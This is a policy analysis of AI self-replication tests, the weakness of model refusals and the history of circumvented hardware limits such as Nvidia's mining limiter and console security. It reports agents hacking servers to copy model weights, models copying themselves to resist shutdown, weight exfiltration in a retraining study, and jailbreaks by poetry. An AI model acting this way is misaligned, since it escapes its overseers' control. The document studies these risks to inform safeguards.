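RepliBench, a set of tests the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers the missing steps. Its 20 groups of tasks involve obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. For example, the model has to pass a financial service's identity checks in one task and buy computing time from a cloud company in another. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives scores for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running.

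A high score on separate tasks does not show that a model can replicate itself. A model that completed each of four independent steps 60% of the time would complete all four only 13% of the time. The tasks are also simplified, and in the real world a model would have to avoid detection. The UK AI Security Institute therefore thought that models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

Five months later, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested several of the steps together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model on it. Agents based on the open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to theirs, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

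| Model | Runs | Refused | Working copy, when the model did not refuse | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 19% | 33% | 27% |

A model's inability to copy itself offers little lasting protection, since only nine months separate Claude Opus 4 from Opus 4.6. The copies also worked. In a separate test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction, and it spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy setting up the next. The four machines were on three continents. The researchers ended the experiment there, although the last copy could have continued.

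The targets were easy, however. Each server had one simple weakness and none of the usual defences, and the agents knew where to find it. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding servers that are both vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, still stated in June that agents could not replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques, citing the UK institute's work from 2025. The Palisade results bring agents considerably closer to doing so, but none of these studies shows a model finding its own targets and surviving against real defenders.

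### Do models copy themselves unprompted?

The UK institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory looked for a subtler tendency, using a task that made copying useful without mentioning it. They told agents to run an online service and keep it available while an automatic process kept shutting down running copies of it. An agent could start more copies in the same place, where the process would shut them down again, or set up a separate service that the process did not affect.

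Of the 21 model variants, 18 started at least one new copy in some of their trials, but only seven set up a separate service in any trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set one up most often, in 70% of trials, compared with 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash made more than three copies in 80% of trials. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, the threat of a shutdown could lead models to copy themselves despite instructions not to.

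Liu and colleagues describe the separate service as an escape from termination. But the agents may simply have done what a human engineer would do with the same instructions, since starting more copies is a standard way to keep a service available. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models want to survive, but better evidence that they will copy themselves when this helps with an assigned task. The Beijing rule would forbid such copying without human approval, whatever the reason.

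The results also show that a model's ability to copy itself is only loosely related to its tendency to do so. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two models that copied themselves in the Fudan tests, started no new copies in the Shanghai tests, though the different software may partly explain this.

Other experiments have produced more troubling behaviour under special conditions. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers further trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. *Signals in the Noise* cites research from 2026 in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to prevent its deletion. A rule that only told a model not to copy itself would not cover that case.

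### Why a refusal is not a fixed barrier

Refusals reduced successful self-copying in the Palisade tests. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33% of the runs in which it cooperated, but in only 15% of all runs. The refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers described the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs with the first server, in none of the 114 runs with the second, and in 78% of runs with later ones. An operator can also try again after a refusal. If GPT-5.4's refusals were independent of one another, the chance of five in a row would be about 6%.

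This inconsistency follows from how refusals work. The same weights produce a model's refusals and its other answers, and no separate component checks each request against a rule. Training makes refusal the likely response to certain kinds of request, but the model usually still has the knowledge to comply, so a request that differs enough from the training examples may get an answer. The Star reports that researchers in Italy got 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls by phrasing requests as poetry.

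Companies can make a model's refusals harder to bypass, especially when they combine them with outside monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a general way past the safeguards of one system and more than seven hours for the other. They have bypassed the safeguards of every system they have tested, so the improvement is in how long it takes.

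Open-weight models are much harder to protect, because people have removed their refusals cheaply through further training. Anyone who downloads one can also run it without monitoring, and the developer cannot repair a copy on someone else's computer.

Some researchers are therefore looking for safeguards that survive modification. One approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Someone who removed the model's refusals would then still have to collect the missing material and train the model on it. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported early evidence that filtering can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while leaving harmless ones intact. But it considered the method's precision and effectiveness unclear, and found that even exploratory academic work had made only limited progress in defending open-weight models.

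Filtering training data also seems poorly suited to preventing self-replication. It should work best on specialised knowledge that appears in few documents, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous. Copying a model requires ordinary skills, such as moving files, installing software and checking that a program runs, and a model without them would be a poor programming assistant. Developers could try to filter out knowledge of hacking instead, but companies use the same knowledge to test their defences. An agent with internet access might also look up whatever its training had left out.

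### What a refusal could do for a ban

A model's refusal cannot enforce a limit on training compute, because training happens before the model is finished. The developer's program, not the unfinished model, controls when to adjust the weights and when to stop. A finished model could refuse to help someone prepare a forbidden run, just as it could refuse to copy itself. This might slow down developers who rely on AI for programming, but they could use a different model or write the code themselves.

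Refusals are more useful for containing existing models. A closed model that reliably refused to copy itself would be less likely to spread by accident, for instance while trying to keep a service running. Developers can add this behaviour without waiting for new chips, and the cloud provider's monitoring can catch some of the cases where the model copies itself anyway.

That protection largely disappears once the weights are public. Qwen3.5-122B runs on two H100s, so a cluster of 16, the largest that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, could run eight copies at once. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one A100, which costs $1–2 an hour to rent. According to *The Closing Window*, a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely fit on an unmonitored cluster too.

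A law like Moravec's could require developers to train refusals into their models, and inspectors could test whether the models complied. But a developer willing to break a ban on training could also leave the refusals out of the new model.

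## What happened when Nvidia limited what its own graphics cards could compute?

In February 2021, Nvidia began selling a graphics card with a built-in limit on how fast it could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. This is the closest precedent for a chip that blocks forbidden AI training, because Nvidia also designs most AI chips and the limit had to detect and restrict a particular computation on hardware that customers controlled.

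### Why Nvidia limited mining

Ethereum miners raced to find a code that the network would accept for the next entry in its shared ledger. The winner received a reward, and a new race began about every 13 seconds. A miner's chance of winning depended on the hash rate, the number of attempts per second, measured in millions (MH/s). Graphics cards could make these attempts quickly, so miners bought them in bulk during a worldwide chip shortage. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) found that four Nvidia models resold for 154% to 257% of their launch prices in the summer of 2021.

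Nvidia responded on 18 February 2021 with an announcement titled *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). The driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. Nvidia also launched a separate line of mining cards, which could not display graphics.

Nvidia wanted to separate gamers from miners, not to stop mining, and it earned money whichever group bought a card. It estimated that miners had contributed $100–300 million, or 4–12%, of its $2.5 billion in fourth-quarter gaming revenue, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia says $100-$300 million of Q4 revenue came from crypto miners*. It expected its mining cards to bring in about $50 million the following quarter.

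According to Windows Central's *Supposedly unhackable RTX 3060 allegedly hacked to improve crypto mining*, Nvidia first said that nobody could hack the card's software to remove the limit, then clarified that "end users" could not. A spokesperson described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware. In practice, the card accepted only drivers and firmware with Nvidia's digital signature.

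### Nvidia's own driver removes the limit

Less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February, journalists confirmed that one of Nvidia's own development drivers lacked part of the limit. In one test, the hash rate rose from 21.7 to more than 41 MH/s, according to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021). Nvidia withdrew the driver, explaining that it "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Other websites already had copies, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reported.

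The handshake did not block the driver, because Nvidia had signed it. Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the driver also had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it indefinitely. They needed only one driver without the full limit, even though every earlier driver for the card had contained it.

The mistake did less damage than it might have because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of the limit's other checks still worked. In a machine with several cards, only the first reached full speed. The mistake therefore helped someone with a single card much more than a large mining operation.

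Nvidia reinstated the limit in a later driver, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. In May, Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* announced that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would also have the limit and would ship from late May labeled "Lite Hash Rate". Cards that Nvidia had already sold kept their full speed.

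### Miners recover the lost speed

On 15 August 2021, an update to the popular mining program NBMiner raised the hash rate of limited cards from 50% to 68–70% of full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). In early May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* confirmed this on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose hash rate rose from 77 to about 109 MH/s.

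Two models with a newer version of the limit, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, stayed restricted slightly longer. NiceHash soon brought them to about 90% of full speed, as Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported. On most of the cards that Nvidia limited from May 2021, the restriction halved miners' speed for less than three months and reduced it by about 30% for almost nine more.

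Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. The next month, Nvidia released a driver that reportedly no longer contained the limit, although the release notes did not mention this. PC Gamer tested the driver by mining a related currency on an RTX 3080 Ti, and the hash rate rose from 75 to 103 MH/s (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*).

### The 2022 data theft

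Between the partial and the full bypass, a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. The theft became public on 23 February 2022. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a terabyte of data and leaked a 20-gigabyte archive, according to Deepwatch, a security company. In a message quoted by Sophos, another security company, the group threatened to publish Nvidia's hardware files unless Nvidia removed the limit from all its 30-series cards. ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists* reported that the group later demanded instead that Nvidia make its drivers open source by 4 March.

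Lapsus$ also claimed to be selling a tool for removing the limit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hackers Threaten to Release Mining-Limiter Killer* questioned this, since the group was unlikely to want Nvidia to make the tool worthless by removing the limit itself. But people who had seen the leaked data said it matched the group's other claims, including its claim to have information about a security processor inside Nvidia's chips.

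Nvidia did not give in, and NiceHash restored full speed about ten weeks after the theft became public. Whether the stolen data helped is unknown. Mann's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* notes that NiceHash kept its method secret. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* suggests that Lapsus$ never had the chance to publish a bypass because police had apparently arrested its members.

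Lapsus$, the group behind the theft, attacked dozens of companies and agencies. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) describes it as loosely organised, with several juvenile members and no state backing. The attackers bribed employees, tricked others and exploited known flaws, but did not use newly discovered ones. If such a group could get into Nvidia's network, a government's intelligence service probably could too. For AI chips, the most damaging theft would be of the private key that signs firmware or licences.

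### Did the limit change who bought the cards?

Halving a card's hash rate made it less profitable but not useless. According to Wilson's figures, the RTX 3080 earned about $11.75 a day at full speed in early September 2021, cost $699 at launch and resold for $1,661 on average that summer.

| Hash rate | Days to earn back the launch price | Days to earn back the resale price |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 59 | 141 |
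| 70%, as from August 2021 | 85 | 202 |
| 50%, as Nvidia intended | 119 | 283 |

These figures leave out electricity and assume constant earnings. Even so, a miner who found a limited card at its launch price would have recouped that price sooner than one who bought an unlimited card from a reseller. A 50% cut was therefore too small to deter miners during the shortage.

Several miners bought limited cards anyway, according to PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*. One, who called the limit "pointless", owned some 95 cards, about 20 of them limited. Another bought nearly 30 limited cards because they were easier to find. A third used them to mine a currency the limit did not cover. NiceHash said the limit "did not discourage miners at all". But NiceHash's business depends on miners, and these interviews leave out anyone who decided not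 to buy. The third miner had bought limited cards because resellers had already taken the others, so the limit may at least have made those cards a second choice.

Nvidia's evidence is no better. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, called the limit and the separate mining cards "an effective strategy" for getting graphics cards to gamers, but admitted that the company could not easily quantify how much of its gaming revenue came from mining, PCGamesInsider.biz reported. She had also argued that the shortage would have been just as bad without miners, according to GameSpot's *Nvidia Doesn't Believe Crypto Mining Is The Reason For GPU Shortages*. If she was right, keeping miners away could not have helped gamers much.

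Resale prices suggest that mining demand remained strong after the limited cards appeared. Wilson found that between June and September 2021, a 1% rise in the price of Ethereum's currency went with a 0.22% rise in the resale price of the RTX 3080. But Wilson did not separate limited cards from unlimited ones, so the data cannot show how miners would have behaved without the limit. *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* attributes the later easing of the shortage mainly to the fall in cryptocurrency prices and the end of Ethereum mining. The limit probably reduced some miners' profits, but there is no good evidence that it moved many cards from miners to gamers.

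### How far does the comparison with AI training go?

Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cites the mining limit as a precedent in a call for proposals that offers $2–10 million for work on hardware-enabled mechanisms. Longview argues that standard security features enforce Nvidia's rule and that engineers could build similar systems for AI chips. It describes the limit in the present tense and does not mention that miners defeated it, although the call cites research from 2025, long after Nvidia had reportedly dropped the limit. The history supports the more modest claim that a chipmaker can put such a limit into a mass-market product but may not be able to maintain it.

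Nvidia's task of detecting Ethereum mining was easier than detecting forbidden AI training would be. Every Ethereum miner had to run the same published algorithm, because the network rejected results from any other. AI developers can change their code and model designs whenever they like, and training shares much of its arithmetic with inference and scientific computing. If miners could defeat a detector built for one fixed algorithm, a detector for forbidden training is unlikely to do better.

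Nvidia's cards ran at full speed unless the driver recognised mining, so a miner kept full speed whenever the driver failed to recognise it. The licences in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* do not depend on recognising what a chip is computing, so its owner would gain nothing by disguising the work.

A licence would not, however, protect against a mistake like Nvidia's in March 2021. If the maker signed firmware that lacked the licence check, chips would accept it as genuine. Petrie's design requires rollback protection, which stops an updated chip from returning to older firmware, including the faulty version. But an owner who had already installed the faulty version could refuse the next update. Regulators would need another way to find those chips, such as inspections or remote attestation.

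An AI limit would also have to slow chips much more than Nvidia's did. If chips ran forbidden training at half speed, a developer could make up the loss by buying twice as many. If they fell back to 1% of normal performance, as RAND has proposed, the developer would need a hundred times as many.

The comparison is too pessimistic in another respect. Nvidia sold its cards to the public and did not inspect how buyers used them, and NiceHash could openly advertise software that removed the limit. Under a ban, selling such software could be a crime, and inspectors could visit the data centres that hold large numbers of AI chips. Longview, drawing on work by Aarne, Fist and Withers, thinks that built-in limits would be most useful against "covert" adversaries, who want to break the rules but fear being caught. Against them, a limit only has to make tampering costly or likely to be detected. The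 mining limit did not test this, because miners had no reason to fear being caught.

Longview expects a state that does not mind being caught to succeed at tampering. The same worry arose over the RTX 5090D, a graphics card Nvidia designed for China because of US export rules. According to a single post on a Chinese forum, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*, the card restricts its own performance when it detects mining or some AI work, though not generative AI. Before the card's release, HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* had warned that a signed driver without the restriction might leak from Nvidia again, and that this time Chinese intelligence agents might try to obtain it.

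## How long have limits built into other devices lasted?

Nvidia's mining limit lost part of its effect within three months and nearly all of it within a year. Other built-in limits have lasted from a day to several decades. The table below compares eleven of them by the time from launch to first public defeat, though some remained useful after that.

| Limit | What it restricted | Who wanted it gone | How long it held | What ended it |
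|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive action links on nuclear weapons, 1960s | Arming a weapon without a code | Thieves, rogue officers, hostile states | No publicly known defeat | – |
| Payment-card chips, 1990s | Copying a bank card | Thieves | Still in use | – |
| DVD copy protection, 1996 | Copying films, playing them on unlicensed players | Film copiers, Linux users | 3 years | Exposed key, weak encryption |
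| HDCP encryption of video cables, 2000 | Copying video on its way to the screen | Film copiers, unlicensed manufacturers | 10 years | Related device keys, leaked master key |
| Clipper encryption chip, 1993 | Private calls that the government could not decrypt | Cryptographers, civil libertarians | 1 year | Weak integrity check, lack of buyers |
| First Xbox, 2001 | Copied games, unofficial software | Hobbyists, pirates | 4 months | Flaws in the start-up checks |
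| PlayStation 3, 2006 | Copied games, full use of the hardware | Hobbyists, pirates | Nearly 4 years | Software flaw, then misuse of signing keys |
| Xbox One, 2013 | Copied games, unofficial software | Hobbyists, pirates | 12 years | Physical interference with the chip |
| Activation lock on iPhones, 2013 | Using a stolen phone | Thieves | Still in use | Partial bypasses on some older models |
| DJI no-fly limits for drones, 2013 | Flying near airports, prisons and similar sites | Some pilots | Third parties altered them while they were in force | Altered software, then DJI's own decision |
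| Denuvo copy protection, 2014 | Copied PC games | Pirates | Hours to years, depending on the game | Separate cracks, then one general method |

### Game consoles

Game consoles are the best series of comparable cases, because a few companies have attempted the same task repeatedly. Microsoft designed the first Xbox to block copied games, unofficial applications and other operating systems (Steil 2005, *17 Mistakes Microsoft made in the Xbox Security System*). The console was supposed to check for a valid digital signature before running any software, and the same kind of check would protect the firmware of an AI chip.

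Michael Steil was one of the programmers who got Linux to run on the Xbox. His *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010) lists eight consoles, four Apple products and a television decoder, and gives the time hackers took to break 12 of the 13. The median was three and a half months. The first iPad lasted one day, the Wii a month, the first Xbox four months, the Xbox 360 a year and the PlayStation 3 four years.

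Better security usually took longer to break. Steil attributes the two exceptions to hackers' lack of interest. The GameCube had weak protection but lasted a year because most hackers were working on the more powerful Xbox. The PS3 lasted because Sony let its owners install Linux, so hobbyists had little reason to attack it. Sony dropped Linux support from new consoles in September 2009 and removed it from older ones with an update the following April. In August 2010, a company announced a device that let the PS3 run copied games. That December, a team called fail0verflow published a way to defeat the console's security completely and gave the removal of Linux as its motive, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*. Counted from September 2009, the PS3's security lasted only 11 months, about as long as the Xbox 360's.

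Steil concluded that hobbyists who want to run their own software do most of the hacking, and that piracy is a side effect. Several readers of the post disagreed. One pointed out that sellers of $150 add-on chips could hardly expect to make their money from hobbyists, and others doubted that anyone could have developed the PS3 device in the few months after Sony's update. The evidence does not settle the dispute, but the PS3's history somewhat supports the idea that more people try to break a limit when it blocks harmless uses. If so, a rule that exempted small clusters of AI chips, as the MIRI draft would, should provoke fewer skilled attackers than one that required a licence for every chip.

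Steil also counts very different defeats in the same way. Another reader objected that the first Xbox had a flaw in a part Microsoft could not update, while Microsoft and Sony could fix the early flaws in the Xbox 360 and PS3. Owners who installed the updates could no longer use those hacks, so the first break often came well before the limit stopped working for most people.

Microsoft did much better with its third console, the Xbox One. In the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) said that hackers had modified every earlier console to run pirated games, but had not managed this with the Xbox One in almost six years. Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD had built a custom processor for it that treated everything it read from the hard drive, and even from its own main memory, as untrusted. Chen made the same claim for the PlayStation 4, but that claim no longer holds, since Semiconductor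 Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* notes that other consoles from the same era were eventually modified.

The Xbox One also limited the damage that any one flaw could do. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference talk summary, Microsoft protected each layer of software separately and changed the keys between versions, so someone who broke one version could not decrypt or run later updates. The exception was a tiny start-up program that Microsoft burned permanently into the processor.

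In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen revealed a way to defeat that program using hardware fault injection, which means physically disturbing a chip so that it makes a mistake. According to an account quoted by the security writer Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, the attack gives control of all the console's software, and Microsoft cannot repair the flaw with an update. But the attack works only on the original 2013 model and is too complex for most owners, as TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* explains. Microsoft had already been selling the console's successor for more than five years when the attack was revealed, so the limit outlasted the product's commercial life.

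The limits on Microsoft's three consoles held for four months, a year and 12 years. The third console's limits may have lasted longest partly because Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a restricted developer mode, which removed one motive for hacking. Microsoft's experience with the earlier consoles probably helped too. The designers of the first AI chips with built-in limits would have no such experience of their own, although they could learn from Microsoft's.

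An AI chip would need a limit that lasted much longer than most consoles' did. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a chip remains useful for the most advanced AI for 2.7 to 3.9 years. Of the 12 devices in Steil's list for which the time to circumvention is known, only the PS3 held that long. The limit would have to last even longer under the MIRI draft, because older chips could reach its low threshold for many years.

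### Copy protection and the value of delay

Film companies encrypted DVDs and licensed the keys to manufacturers of approved players. In 1999, three years after the first discs went on sale, hobbyists published a program that decrypted them. The key in one licensed software player was not properly hidden, and the encryption was also weak. The film companies could not change the discs and players that people already owned, and anyone with a computer could run the program.

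High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) protects video on its way from a player or set-top box to a screen. Each licensed device has its own keys, so that stealing one device's keys should not expose the others. But the licensing authority derived all the keys from one master secret, and *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2001) showed that the keys from a few dozen devices could reveal it. Manufacturers adopted the system regardless. In September 2010, someone published the master key, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine (Dark Reading, *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*). Giving each device its own keys is therefore useful only if an attacker cannot work out one device's keys from those of others.

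The leak did less damage than the DVD program did. Copying video with the master key required special hardware, so the main threat came from manufacturers willing to sell illegal equipment, according to an assessment quoted in Schneier's *Master HDCP Key Cracked*. TechSpot reported that Intel expected several hundred licensed companies to keep using HDCP and was prepared to sue sellers of illegal devices. Contracts and copyright law still restrained companies that had something to lose, even after the encryption had failed.

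Computer games provide better data on what a delay is worth. Many publishers protect their PC games with Denuvo, software that makes a game hard to alter and copy. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games with Denuvo that went on sale between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Pirates cracked some of them quickly and others late or not at all. Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings explained the difference, according to Heise's *Games*. Since the timing looked random, he could compare games cracked early with games cracked late almost as he would in a randomized experiment.

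TechSpot reported that a crack soon after release cost a game about 20% of its total revenue, while one that came after 12 weeks cost almost nothing. It also gave 15% as the average share of total revenue that Denuvo protected, whereas Heise gave 15% as the average loss during the first 12 weeks. According to both reports, the benefit is concentrated in those weeks. Several large publishers use Denuvo only around a game's launch and remove it some months later, since customers dislike it and it can cause technical problems.

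Publishers need their protection to last through the first three months, but a limit enforcing a ban on AI training would have to work continuously for as long as the chips exist. A developer with about 770 H100s who defeated the limit for one month could complete a forbidden model, and restoring the limit afterwards would not remove the model.

Denuvo's record also got much worse after the period Volckmann studied. Until 2026, pirates mostly had to defeat it separately in each game, which could take a long time. Then a group called DenuvOwO developed a general method of giving the protection false information about the computer. Pirates used it on major new games within hours of release, according to TechSpot. By late April, they had reportedly bypassed Denuvo on every PC game that did not require a virtual-reality headset, and on one game before its official release (The FPS Review, *Denuvo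 Has Now Been Bypassed on Every Non-VR PC Game*). Security specialists call such a discovery a class break, because it defeats a protection on every product of the same design. Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, promised a countermeasure, and one later game held out for days instead of hours.

Irdeto's Denuvo subsidiary also turned to the courts. In September 2026, it sued an anonymous hacker known as voices38, who had been removing the protection from games one at a time. The complaint lists 26 games and relies on a US law against breaking digital locks, according to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*. The group DenuvOwO was not sued, but it announced that it was giving up after Irdeto tried to learn the hacker's identity through the court, according to Sobiraj's (2026) *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*. Fear of being identified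 may have stopped the group, which Irdeto's engineers had failed to do. However, other people still know the method, and voices38 had already cracked more games by the time Denuvo filed the complaint.

### Limits that lost their backers

A limit can also end because a government or manufacturer stops supporting it. The US government's Clipper chip had both a technical flaw and too few buyers.

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it. The resulting chip, Clipper, encrypted calls with a strong secret cipher but let the authorities decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, split into two parts held by separate agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing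 the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators with a wiretap could record the block, obtain both parts of the chip's key and decrypt the conversation. To stop users from leaving out the block, a receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid one.

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, tested how well the chips enforced this rule, using a sample of a related product supplied by the NSA. Blaze (2011) recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the receiving chip relied on a checksum of only 16 bits, which was too short to guarantee that the block was genuine. Someone could therefore use the strong cipher without giving the government a way in. Blaze wrote up the finding in April 1994, a year after the government announced Clipper. The chip's tamper-resistant hardware did not stop him, because he worked entirely through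 its normal interface. A designer of AI chips could make a similar mistake by protecting the chip well against physical attack but checking the messages it accepts too weakly.

Clipper was in trouble before anyone found the flaw. Critics had asked why criminals would buy encryption that the government had announced it could read, why companies should pay for special chips when ordinary software could soon do the same job, and how the government would protect its store of keys. The only full product was AT&T's telephone device, which cost more than $1,000, and the government had to secure AT&T's cooperation by promising to buy a significant quantity. The government had abandoned the scheme by 1998.

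Clipper failed commercially because customers had alternatives. AI developers who wanted to break a ban would also look for unrestricted chips. The security specialist Rohlf (2024) warns that built-in limits offer no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has them, since an adversary will take the easiest route to the computing power it needs.

The Chinese drone maker DJI introduced no-fly limits in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for drones, to keep pilots from straying into restricted airspace around airports, prisons and government buildings. The restricted drones had many buyers, but other companies and hobbyists found ways to remove the limits. DJI eventually replaced the limits with warnings, first in the UK and parts of the European Union in 2024 and then in the United States on 13 January 2025. A pilot in the United States who approaches a restricted area now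 gets an alert but can keep flying.

DJI (2025) said that pilots bear the final responsibility for their flights and that authorities could now enforce the rules more easily with Remote ID, a system that identifies drones in the air. Some people suspected that the change in the United States was retaliatory, but DJI denied this, according to AOPA's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*. DJI had introduced the limits voluntarily, so it was free to withdraw them. Nvidia likewise withdrew its mining limit once Ethereum no longer needed miners. A government that relied on chipmakers to maintain a limit on AI training would have to require this by law and keep the law in force.

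DJI's explanation also suggests that identifying violators can partly replace blocking them. Instead of shutting down automatically, an AI chip would then produce signed reports of what it had computed. An aviation authority can fine a pilot after a forbidden flight, but a report that arrives after a forbidden training run may come too late.

### Limits that still work

Each payment card has a chip containing a secret key unique to that card. For each purchase, the chip uses the key to compute a code from the amount and other details that change each time, and the bank can check this code before approving the payment. A thief who records a code cannot reuse it, and one who extracts a card's key gains access to only one account, which the bank can block. Researchers have found flaws in the system, and criminals have exploited some of them. But much of the fraud has moved to online shopping,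 where shops don't read the chip, because online fraud is easier than copying the chip.

Apple introduced its activation lock in 2013. When someone sets up an erased iPhone, the phone contacts Apple's servers, which won't activate it without the owner's account password. Thieves can still trick owners into revealing their passwords or sell the phone for parts, and flaws in some older models allow partial bypasses. The iPhone's other restrictions depend partly on the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) calls this processor highly reliable and credits it with helping to deter theft. The first iPhone was much less secure, and Steil recorded its restrictions as holding for 11 days.

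Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, first to weapons stationed in Europe. Later versions sit deep inside the weapon, and some disable it after too many wrong codes. There is no public report of anyone defeating one. But soldiers also guard the weapons, so a thief would have to get hold of one and then break the lock before anyone recovered it.

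These limits have an advantage over those in consoles, because the person who rightfully holds the device usually wants the limit to work. Cardholders do not want thieves to copy their cards, and phone owners do not want a stolen phone to be worth anything. The attacker is an outsider, often with little time, whereas a console's owner may be the attacker and can spend years studying the machine at home. A developer who wanted to break a ban on AI training would be in the console owner's position, with a larger budget.

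Online checks also help protect cards and phones. A bank can decline a payment and Apple can refuse to activate a phone, whatever the thief does to the device itself. Sony similarly required PS3 owners to install its update before they could use the console's online features. This works because people want to use these devices over a network. But a cluster of AI chips can train a model without an outside connection, so a regulator would have to make the chips depend on something else, such as Petrie's expiring licences.

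Giving every chip its own independent key also helps, because an attacker may have to repeat the work for each one. Rohlf considers it essential that the cost of an attack rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. A single software flaw, by contrast, could unlock all of them cheaply. Even with separate keys, the cost per chip has to be high. Suppose that breaking into one H100 took $10,000 of laboratory work. Unlocking the 770 needed for a month-long run of 10^24 FLOP would add $7.7 million to the roughly $24 million spent on the chips. An increase of about a third would not stop a state or a large company. For a bank card, the same $10,000 would be more than most thieves could hope to steal.

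The closest equivalent to the guards around nuclear weapons is the MIRI draft's monitored facilities, where inspectors could notice if someone removed a chip or opened its enclosure. A built-in limit there would only have to hold until the inspectors intervened. Owners of unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s would have as much time as they liked to get around the limit.

CNAS and Rohlf agree that the success of a limit in a consumer product does not prove that one on AI chips would hold. CNAS warns that manufacturers do not usually design commercial mechanisms to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware, and wants governments and industry to strengthen them first. Rohlf accepts that the Secure Enclave has largely held up in recent years, but expects an adversary to invest far more in defeating export controls on AI chips than anyone has in unlocking an iPhone.

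### Famous failures and unnoticed successes

This history overrepresents failures, because broken limits make news more often than limits that hold, such as a bank card that nobody managed to copy. The share that failed should therefore not be treated as the probability that a limit on AI chips would fail. CNAS gives several examples that attract little attention. Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised, and many video games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. But CNAS was arguing for such mechanisms, so its list is selective too.

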